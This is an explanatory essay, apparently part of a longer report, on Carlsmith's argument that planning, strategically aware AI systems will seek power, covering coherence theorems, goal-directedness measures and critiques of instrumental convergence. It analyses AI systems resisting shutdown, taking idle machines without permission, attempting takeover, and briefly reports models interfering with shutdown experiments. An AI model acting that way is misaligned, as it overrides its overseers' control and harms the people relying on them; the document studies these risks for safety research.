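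A couch potato might become a brilliant chemist through years of quiet study and still love idle evenings. Someone who learned chemistry through a series of contests that rewarded ruthless ambition might come to want power. If AI training resembles the contests, Carlsmith's worry is reasonable, but the reason is the training, not the concept of an objective. He concedes that many people who are very good at science are like couch potatoes in many respects, so it isn't hard to imagine improving a system's scientific ability without making it much more interested in power.

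### A money pump

Some writers have argued that sufficiently capable agents must have consistent goals, because inconsistency makes agents lose things they value. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to this idea, starts with the example of pizza toppings. A person can reasonably like any topping, but someone whose preferences go in a circle could pay for each swap to a topping they prefer and end up with the one they started with.

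Suppose an agent prefers mushroom pizza to onion, pineapple to mushroom, and onion to pineapple. It will pay ten cents to exchange a slice for one it prefers. It starts with an onion slice and a dollar. A trader sells it mushroom, then pineapple, then onion. After these three trades, it has an onion slice again and 70 cents. After ten trades, it has no money. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

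It is impossible to give the toppings scores that match these preferences, because they would have to satisfy

u(onion) < u(mushroom) < u(pineapple) < u(onion)

and no number is smaller than itself. An agent is *coherent*, in the sense that matters here, if some set of scores does match its preferences, including its preferences between gambles. It then chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility.

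The argument from coherence to danger has three steps. First, agents that don't maximize expected utility are vulnerable to losses like these. Second, advanced AI systems won't accept such losses, so they will maximize expected utility. Third, such agents are likely to pursue goals, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Critics have disputed the first and third steps.

### Coherent behavior without a goal

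Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the last step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes his argument that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

Carlsmith gives a randomly twitching robot as an example of something that doesn't plan. Suppose a utility function awards a point each time the robot moves exactly as it did, and nothing otherwise. The robot gets a perfect score, so it counts as maximizing utility, although it isn't trying to do anything. If coherence is compatible with every possible behavior, you can't infer from a system's coherence that it has goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examined the dispute and found Shah broadly correct, but described the issue as more complex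 than he had presented it.

An obvious objection is that this utility function is a trick, and that the pizza agent could use it too by claiming to value trading in circles. Developers usually train AI systems to achieve results, and a system that paid to trade in circles would get worse results, so training would tend to remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but it is a prediction about how companies will train their systems and doesn't follow from a theorem about consistent preferences.

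In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that there is pressure toward goal-directed behavior, meaning consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. For example, a purchasing agent might plan to cut costs but also habitually renew old contracts. If it notices that the habit wastes money, its cost-cutting plans give it a reason to drop the habit. The habit involves no planning, so it doesn't lead the agent to resist the change. After enough such conflicts, an agent that was only partly goal-directed could become much more so.

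The strength of this pressure toward consistency depends on how often inconsistency leaves an agent worse off, and on whether the agent notices and can change itself. Many people have inconsistent preferences all their lives without anyone exploiting them. The pressure also doesn't determine what the agent will consistently want. Someone who likes quiet evenings at home might resolve every contradiction in their preferences and just get better at arranging quiet evenings.

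### Incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
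- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of some third option is mixed into both.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem contains no claim about exploitation. Thornley reviewed the other results called coherence theorems and found that none showed that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. One, the Complete Class Theorem, does concern policies that lose out for no benefit, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

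Completeness excludes a common state of mind, though it may seem trivial because an agent always has to choose something. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still can't decide after the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

A gap in your preferences can lead to a loss. Suppose you can take the egg with a dollar, or move on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. You might move on, because you don't prefer the egg and dollar to the album. You might then take the egg, because you don't prefer the album to the egg. You would end up a dollar worse off than if you had accepted the first offer.

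Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have passed up the egg with a dollar, you can't take the egg alone, so you take the album. The policy never makes you act against your preferences if your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming and you can take your own later choices into account. An agent that follows it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, but money pumps that target the gaps in its preferences won't work. Philosophers have also devised money pumps against agents that violate the other three conditions, but Thornley points out that the most careful versions, by Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

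*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a later discussion, reports that Thornley had trouble giving concrete examples of such agents when commenters asked for them. The choices of such an agent might also increasingly resemble those of an agent with complete preferences as it turns down more offers. After you turn down the egg plus a dollar, for example, you act for the rest of the sequence as though you preferred the album to the egg.

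Even if Thornley is entirely right, an agent with gaps in its preferences can still plan. You could work for years to recover a lost album without knowing whether you would trade it for an egg. A planner only needs to rank some of the outcomes it predicts, so this criticism doesn't refute Carlsmith's definition. It would, however, undermine attempts to prove that advanced AI systems must have unified goals.

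### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) later named the kind of agent the objection concerns. It distinguishes *clean* from *messy* goal-directedness. In the clean kind, a model's thinking divides neatly into a goal and an engine that pursues it. In the messy kind, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, which makes it much harder to separate the model's ultimate goals from its intermediate steps, beliefs and abilities.

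AlphaZero's goal is fairly cleanly separated from its search. If an engineer reversed the scoring and retrained the value estimates to match, the same search would look for ways to lose. A similar change is hard to imagine in a couch potato, whose love of video games is mixed up with skills, friendships and memories of the gym. The separation is also messy in the chess network whose look-ahead found winning sacrifices in its middle layers, because a cautious tendency then led it to play safer moves.

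A messy system isn't necessarily brittle. Carlsmith also mentions "sphex-ish" systems, named after a wasp with rigid routines. They seem to pursue a goal, but they rely on heuristics that stop promoting it when circumstances change slightly. A system that isn't sphex-ish adjusts and keeps promoting the goal. For example, people are messy inside, but someone who wants to attend a wedding will find another flight if the airline cancels the first.

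Brittleness matters more than messiness for predicting whether a system will seek power. A system with a messy set of impulses could still seek power if it reliably finds new ways to reach the same result, since gaining power could be one of them. A brittle system probably couldn't adapt in this way, however tidy its code. But messiness does make people more likely to misjudge a system's objectives, because there may be no single place to look for them, and an impulse that was never active in a test could change the system's plan.

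### Predictable as an agent, or built like one

Whether a messy system has objectives depends on what it means to have one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. If you can beat a chess program only by assuming that it wants to win, that is enough to justify the assumption, whether or not anything inside the program resembles a human desire.

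The rival view is that a system's inner structure determines whether it has goals. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot whose program finds anything that looks blue and shoots it with a laser. Onlookers might say that the robot wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but it will also shoot at a blue hologram, which doesn't reduce the amount of blue. They could add an exception for holograms to the goal, and then more exceptions. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve and concludes that the robot is just following its program, not minimizing anything.

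Dennett's test would probably give the same answer here once it included the hologram, since the supposed goal predicts the wrong behavior. The two views give different answers for a system that acts like a planner in every situation but contains only an enormous list of responses. No one could build such a list for the real world, so the practical question for AI safety is how to predict behavior in untested situations. On either view, examining a system's inner structure can help with that, as it did when researchers predicted the Sokoban agent's route from its internal activity.

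Carlsmith's "close enough" standard resembles Dennett's, but it also requires that the predictions assume the system has a world model and criteria for ranking outcomes. Predicting a thermostat by saying that it "wants" 20 degrees therefore isn't enough.

Predictive success also doesn't pick out one objective. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that there is no unique way to divide a policy into a planning algorithm and a reward function, and that watching the policy in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity. For example, if a chess player loses every game, every move fits both a hopeless player who wants to win and an expert who wants to lose. Lessons would help the first player win but help the second lose faster, so a wrong guess about the objective could lead to a badly wrong prediction about a more capable version of the same player. An observer has to assume something about how the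 player thinks, or find evidence of it, to choose between the two accounts.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right. It can see where the cheese is, and it moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

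1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Suppose a goal. Here the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Work out what mice with this goal would do at every level of skill. For each average score a mouse could achieve, take the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill.
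4. Find which of these predictions best fits the real mouse, and subtract the accuracy of pure guessing.

The formula for a single choice is

goal-directedness = average of ln(predicted probability of the actual move) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)

If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each direction 50% yields ln ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

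| What the mouse does | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues intend the score in the last row, though it may look like an error. Reliably missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than reliably finding it. They note that a small change to the formula would make the score negative.

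The measure has several sensible properties. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The randomly twitching robot scores zero for every goal, although Shah's argument lets it count as a utility maximizer. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. A mouse that made ten such choices perfectly could score 6.9, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

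MacDermott and colleagues extend the method to cases where the goal is unknown, such as a recommendation system that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unspecified way. The method then searches a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. Shah's trick works again if the class is too broad. If the class includes the goal of moving exactly as the system moves, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score, including the robot that shoots blue things. How meaningful the score is therefore depends on which goals the investigator chooses to consider.

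A high score also isn't evidence of planning. A mouse that imagined both directions and chose the better one would get 0.69, and so would a mouse with a simple reflex to follow its nose. A low score could mean that the mouse doesn't care about cheese or that it has poor eyesight. To tell which, an experimenter would have to test separately what the mouse can do, then see how much of that ability it uses to get cheese.

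### Testing language models for coherence

A researcher could easily test a language model's preferences by asking it directly to choose between pairs of outcomes and counting how often its answers form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of answers, two of them circular, so a model that answered at random would produce circles a quarter of the time. A much lower rate would be evidence of consistent ranking.

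A model that must pick one of two answers can't report a preferential gap, so a forced-choice experiment would make its preferences look complete whether or not they were. The researcher could adapt Thornley's test by slightly improving one outcome and checking whether the model's choice changes. The model's answers might also be a poor guide to its actions. It could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire because its training data contained many similar rankings, yet use quite different criteria when it plans as an agent.

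Another approach is to look at mistakes. Suppose an agent is supposed to spend $100 on each of many identical jobs. One version always spends $120. Another spends $80 half the time and $120 the other half. The average squared error is 400 in both cases, and it divides into a systematic part and a random part:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The first agent's error is entirely systematic (20² + 0), and the second's is entirely random (0 + 400). If more capable systems mostly made random errors, their failures would look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Systematic errors would be more worrying, but they wouldn't prove that the agent had a wrong objective, since it might always overspend because of a fixed habit or an outdated price list.

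The experiments on shutdown and sabotage suggest that language-model agents can be coherent within a task but much less coherent across tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the same experiment in nearly every run, but Claude models behaved differently when the AI's name or the type of situation changed.

This pattern is a bigger problem for the view that a single hidden goal drives everything a model does than for Carlsmith's prediction, which only needs objectives to hold steady in the situation at hand. But a scenario that lasts a few dozen messages can't show whether an agent would keep the same aims through months of work, when its instructions, notes and apparent role might all change.

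### The argument without objectives

Garfinkel said he would often much rather talk about a system's behavior, or the learning and planning that shape it, than about its objectives. In a footnote, Carlsmith gives an alternative argument that focuses on behavior rather than objectives. He uses the results a system has brought about in many circumstances to predict what it will do in a new one.

Suppose an AI agent has raised a company's sales in hundreds of towns by changing prices, advertisements and opening hours. In the next town, buying the only newspaper would raise sales further. On this version of the argument, we might expect the agent to buy the newspaper, and we don't have to assume anything about what the agent wants.

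The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agent's past behavior will carry over to the new town. If the agent predicts how each option would affect sales and picks the best, we can see why it might buy a newspaper even though it has never bought one before. But if we know only that it has raised sales elsewhere, we have to judge whether buying a newspaper is similar enough to changing opening hours for the behavior to carry over. Carlsmith thinks this generalization is plausible for systems optimized across enough circumstances during training, though less so if the training also penalized visible power-seeking.

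Without objectives, one also cannot distinguish misaligned behavior from incompetence. The agent might buy the newspaper because it ranks sales above everything else, or because it wrongly believes that the owners approved the purchase. Correcting its information would solve the problem only in the second case. Carlsmith is willing, if necessary, to stop talking about alignment and speak only of unintended behavior, or of catastrophic behavior. Those terms would be enough to describe a disaster after it happened, but they would be less useful for anticipating one.

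## What membership in the class predicts about seeking power

Carlsmith chose the three properties to support one prediction. He says we should expect an AI system to seek power by default if it plans toward a problematic objective and its world model lets it recognize that seeking power would serve that objective.

He stresses that this is an empirical claim about misaligned APS systems and not part of the definition, so a system could have all three properties and never seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. A system with good objectives may also seek more power, for example by requesting a larger budget, but its objectives can rule out unacceptable ways of getting it.

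The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that a misaligned APS system would seek power in response to some physically possible input, which the system may never receive. The system does harm only if it seeks power in situations it actually encounters.

### Taking idle machines

Imagine a system that has to finish a computation by a deadline. If it waits its turn for the machines it normally uses, it has a 0.6 chance of finishing in time. If it asks for more machines, the chance is 0.8, which allows for a possible refusal. If it takes some idle machines without permission, the chance is 0.95. Success is worth 1 to the system, failure is worth 0, and it counts unpermitted use as a cost *c*. Its expected scores are

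waiting: 0.6

asking: 0.8

taking: 0.95 − c

The system takes the machines only if 0.95 − *c* is greater than 0.8, so *c* must be below 0.15. If *c* is 0.05, taking scores 0.90 and the system takes them. If *c* is 0.20, taking scores 0.75 and it asks. It doesn't need to value machines for their own sake or be hostile to their owner. If the designers wanted it always to ask, the only problem with its objective is that *c* is too small.

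The choice also depends on the alternatives. If nobody is available to ask, the system must either wait or take the machines, and it takes them whenever *c* is below 0.35. The system with a *c* of 0.20 would then take them, although its objective hasn't changed. For any *c* below 1, the system would take the machines in some possible situation, because doing so could turn certain failure into certain success. So a system can fairly easily meet Carlsmith's condition of seeking power on *some* possible input, and meeting it is weak evidence of what the system will do in its normal work.

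Suppose *c* is 0.05, so that the system takes the machines, and remove one property at a time:

- **No agentic planning.** The system might write an accurate report on all three options, but it wouldn't choose any of them for its results. It might still grab machines out of habit. In that case, raising *c* or making the machines less useful wouldn't change what it did.
- **No strategic awareness.** If its world model covers only the computation and its place in the queue, taking the machines isn't among the options it can evaluate. It would leave them alone even if *c* were zero.
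- **No advanced capability.** The system still has the same reason to take the machines, and it will if it knows how to get into them. But people could probably stop it easily, and it would be unlikely to go on to anything worse.

### The grid planner that never considers power

Carlsmith imagines an APS version of his electrical-grid system, which supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This version plans strategically to send electricity only to town A. It understands what it could do with more computers or how it could resist the engineers, but it never considers plans that involve seeking power. It is a counterexample to the prediction that a system with all three APS properties and a bad objective will seek power.

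Ordinary training might produce a system like this. Developers will presumably penalize power-seeking they see, which could reinforce habits of thought that steer the system away from such plans. Carlsmith says it would be great news for safety if this turned out to be easy. But he calls it "a delicate dance", because he thinks the training would have to limit the system's planning in a very specific way. The system would use an accurate model of power to pursue a bad objective, yet consistently overlook the plans in which power would help.

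Garfinkel compares AI planners to people, who rarely consider murdering anyone, perhaps because their upbringing has reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives anyway, because most people are strongly opposed to it and have many other reasons to avoid it. He expects that people who would regularly benefit from murder, such as sociopaths in a lawless place, would consider it much more often. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that a planner would ignore options that would help it.

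The grid system might instead consider seizing power but rank it very low, like a system with a high *c*. Carlsmith thinks the line is blurry between this case and the first, where the system never considers seizing power, but the two could fail differently. A large enough benefit could outweigh a high *c*. A system that never considers seizing power won't do it however large the benefit is, but it could start considering it if it came across a route to power that didn't resemble anything its training had taught it to ignore.

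### Weak planners and strong predictions

Carlsmith says this step is one of the most likely places for his concepts to mislead people. Someone could use a weak idea of planning to conclude that APS systems will exist, then a strong one to predict what they will do. For example, they might count a coding agent as a planner because it writes a to-do list and mostly follows it, which makes premise 1 easier to accept. But premises 3 and 4 require a system that would notice the idle machines, compare taking them with asking for them, and act on the comparison, and an agent that follows a list might do none of this.

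Carlsmith's "close enough" standard guards against this mistake by counting only systems whose behavior people can predict by treating them as planners. But a more demanding definition makes it less likely that anyone will build a system that meets it, so premise 1 is less probable under the strong idea of planning.

If planners by definition respond to benefits they can foresee, then the prediction that they will respond to the benefits of power when nothing outweighs them is almost true by definition, so it adds little to the definition. How often seeking power would be worthwhile for them, and whether they consider it at all when they plan, are still empirical questions.

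Changing how useful power is could reveal both whether a system is strategically aware and which idea of planning fits it. If taking the idle machines raised the chance of success only to 0.82, a planner with a *c* of 0.05 would score that option at 0.77 and ask instead, while a system acting from habit would probably take the machines anyway.

### Why useful things often go unpursued

Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence runs together several claims that need separate support:

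- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, the increase from 0.8 to 0.95 shows only that the idle machines would be useful. Whether the system takes them depends on *c*, and a system that would take a few machines might still refuse to disempower humanity for the sake of a computation.

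A misaligned system would not necessarily try to disempower humans. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The argument for catastrophe requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs the harm. He doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in very capable systems, because many known examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems.

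He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that language models understand the unstated limits of an instruction. But a model's answers are weak evidence about what it would do as an agent, as Claude Mythos 5's attacks in simulations showed.

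In 2021, Carlsmith answered the related objection that many people don't seem to seek much power. His answer resembles his reply to Garfinkel about the couch potato. Most people won't try to start a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This makes it plausible that agents will take power when it is easy to get. It doesn't fully answer the bank-robbery example, because picking up the check needn't hurt anyone. Carlsmith acknowledges that both ethics and difficulty restrain people, so his reply works best for AI systems that lack ethical restraints.

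### What the power-seeking theorems count

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares the ways of assigning values to the states an agent could end up in. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down permanently or enter a room and stay in one of two places. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states. Shutdown gets the highest value in two of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If the room had more places to stay, the agent would avoid shutdown in a larger share of cases.

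Thorstad objects that this result is about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but doesn't show that the agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent could want to be in the best position to save whales or benefit humanity, and that the theorem doesn't establish which goals an agent will have.

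He also doubts that the problem would be hard to fix. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of ten connected states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. There are now 12 final states, and the best one is in Dreamland in five sixths of the possible rankings. If counting states predicts behavior, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that the ten states are nearly the same, counting states is also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

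Thorstad's last objection is that an agent is motivated by the values it has, not by other possible arrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. The important question is how easily his upbringing, or an AI system's training, could have produced different values. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't be used to answer this.

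Carlsmith makes a similar point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), with an example he heard from Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. Car makers choose the arrangement very precisely, though, and Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether AI developers can shape their systems' motivations well enough.

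### Gallow and the cost of pursuit

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, also separates what would be useful to *have* from what it would be rational to *pursue*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. He warns that "will have an incentive" can mean either thing. People can defend the easier claim that power would be useful, then draw conclusions that depend on the harder claim that pursuing it would be rational.

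Some people replied that seeking power would cost a superintelligent agent much less. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about part of the cost, because greater skill wouldn't by itself change how much the system disliked using the idle machines without permission, even if it raised the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99. But effort and the risk of failure are also costs, and greater ability usually reduces both.

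Gallow then tested instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He counts an agent with *n* options as biased toward one of them if its chance of choosing that option is greater than 1/*n*. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's current desires and having more choices later. He found no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources. The bias toward preserving desires is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

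The bias toward later choices may favor gaining power in some cases but not in others. Suppose there are ten doors with a different prize behind each, and a key opens nine of them. If your favorite prize is equally likely to be behind any door, there is a 90% chance that you will want the key. Extra computers could be like the key, since they are useful for many purposes. But taking them could also close off choices, such as by making their owner less willing to cooperate. Having more choices later can also leave more to chance, so two of the biases may conflict. When a commenter raised such a case, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other.

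In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea of convergence. On one of his definitions, an agent gains power if it can still bring about every outcome it could before, with the same probabilities, and can now bring about others too. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the extra power. If its options expand in every direction, it is almost certain to choose the power and would accept a small enough risk to get it. The proofs assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which Carlsmith's definition of a planner doesn't require.

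Tarsney admits that few if any real choices are this clear, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. He also argues that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. The theory therefore predicts little in many ordinary situations, but it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

To avoid assumptions about random goals, *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI system as a cost that doesn't depend on the system's goal. But it accepts that an argument which gives the direction of a motive without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". With the idle machines, for example, knowing that 0.95 is greater than 0.8 gives the direction, but predicting the choice also requires knowing whether *c* is smaller than the difference.

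These criticisms expose an ambiguity in Carlsmith's original inference. "Seeking power would serve the objective" could mean that power would help with one of the system's objectives, or that seeking it would be the system's best choice given all its objectives. The first claim is often true, but it doesn't imply that the system will seek power. The second supports that prediction, but someone has to show that it holds for the systems people build and the situations those systems face.

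### Carlsmith's later conditions

Carlsmith has accepted much of this criticism. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he says he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and in a reply to a critic he called his discussion of it one of the weakest parts of the 2021 report. He still thinks it reasonable to expect a misaligned APS system to seek power on some inputs. But he says that predicting its behavior on the inputs it actually receives requires looking more broadly at its objectives, capabilities and circumstances.

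The 2024 post and the 2025 essay divide the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives.

| Group | Condition | Part of the 2021 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The system can make, compare and carry out plans | Yes |
| Agency | Planning drives its behavior in this case | Implied |
| Agency | It stays coherent enough to finish the plan | Partly |
| Agency | It considers a plan that involves seizing power | No, though strategic awareness makes this possible |
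| Motivation | It cares about causing some outcome in the world | Mostly, since planners rank outcomes |
| Motivation | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and use it | No |
| Incentives | Seizing power looks better to it than every alternative | No |

Three of the conditions clearly go beyond the original properties. The requirement that the system consider seizing power addresses the case of the grid planner. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons a system might not consider it. Someone who goes out to get you a coffee doesn't think about taking over the world to make sure you get it, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbor may be missing a plan they would have liked. The second case is less reassuring, because a hint or a wider search could lead the system to the plan.

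The time-horizon condition rules out planners that care only about the next few minutes. In 2021, Carlsmith discussed short-term objectives as a possible safety measure. He now thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, though some, such as helping a company grow over five years, may be long enough to do so.

The incentive condition replaces the single cost *c* with several factors. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has to consider how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money if she must live on the run, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to fail. In simplified form, she steals if

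p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > N

Here *p* is her chance of success, *A* is the value of what she would gain, *I* is her objection to what she would have to do, *F* is how bad failure would be, and *N* is the value of her best honest alternative.

For the idle machines, let *A* be 0.95, *I* be 0.05, *F* be 0.5 and *N* be 0.8. If the system's chance *p* of getting away with it is 90%, taking the machines scores 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.76, which is less than *N*, so it asks. If *p* is 99%, the score is about 0.89 and it takes them. Its motives are the same in both cases. Better monitoring would lower *p*, and approving more requests would raise *N*. Carlsmith calls these measures *option control* and shaping what the system wants *motivation control*. He thinks people will often need both.

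### When taking power is easy

The new list has no separate condition for advanced capability, which matters mainly because it raises the system's chance of success and gives it more methods to choose from. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on the extreme assumption that a system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure. If it objected to lying or killing, it could probably find a method that it didn't count as either. It would then need only a slight preference for the world after a takeover to attempt one.

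Bostrom gives the example of an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith notes that this plan makes sense only if the takeover carries almost no risk. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less attractive. Its appeal also depends on the kind of takeover. Someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want to rule it after a nuclear war.

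A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because an AI system could sell its services and lawfully buy all the paperclips it wanted. Another replied that Carlsmith's assumption of an easy takeover already accounts for losses from fighting and the risk of defeat. It does, but it doesn't account for how much the system could gain lawfully. If a system can get nearly everything it wants by trading, even a slight aversion to force could be enough to make it choose trade.

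Like Tarsney's result about near-absolute power, this suggests that the prediction is strongest for systems far above the capability threshold Carlsmith set in 2021. A system only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could be an APS system, but it would run a serious risk of failing if it tried to take over. Its behavior would depend on details that the three properties don't specify, such as how much it objects to deception and what it could gain by cooperating.

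Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because people want AI that can run experiments and companies. In 2025 he thought existing agents already met many of these conditions. He is much less sure that the incentive condition will hold, even for superintelligent agents. He also warns that several AI systems might be able to take over together even if none could alone. They would have to coordinate, and systems with different goals would have to share what they gained, so each would have less reason to join in.
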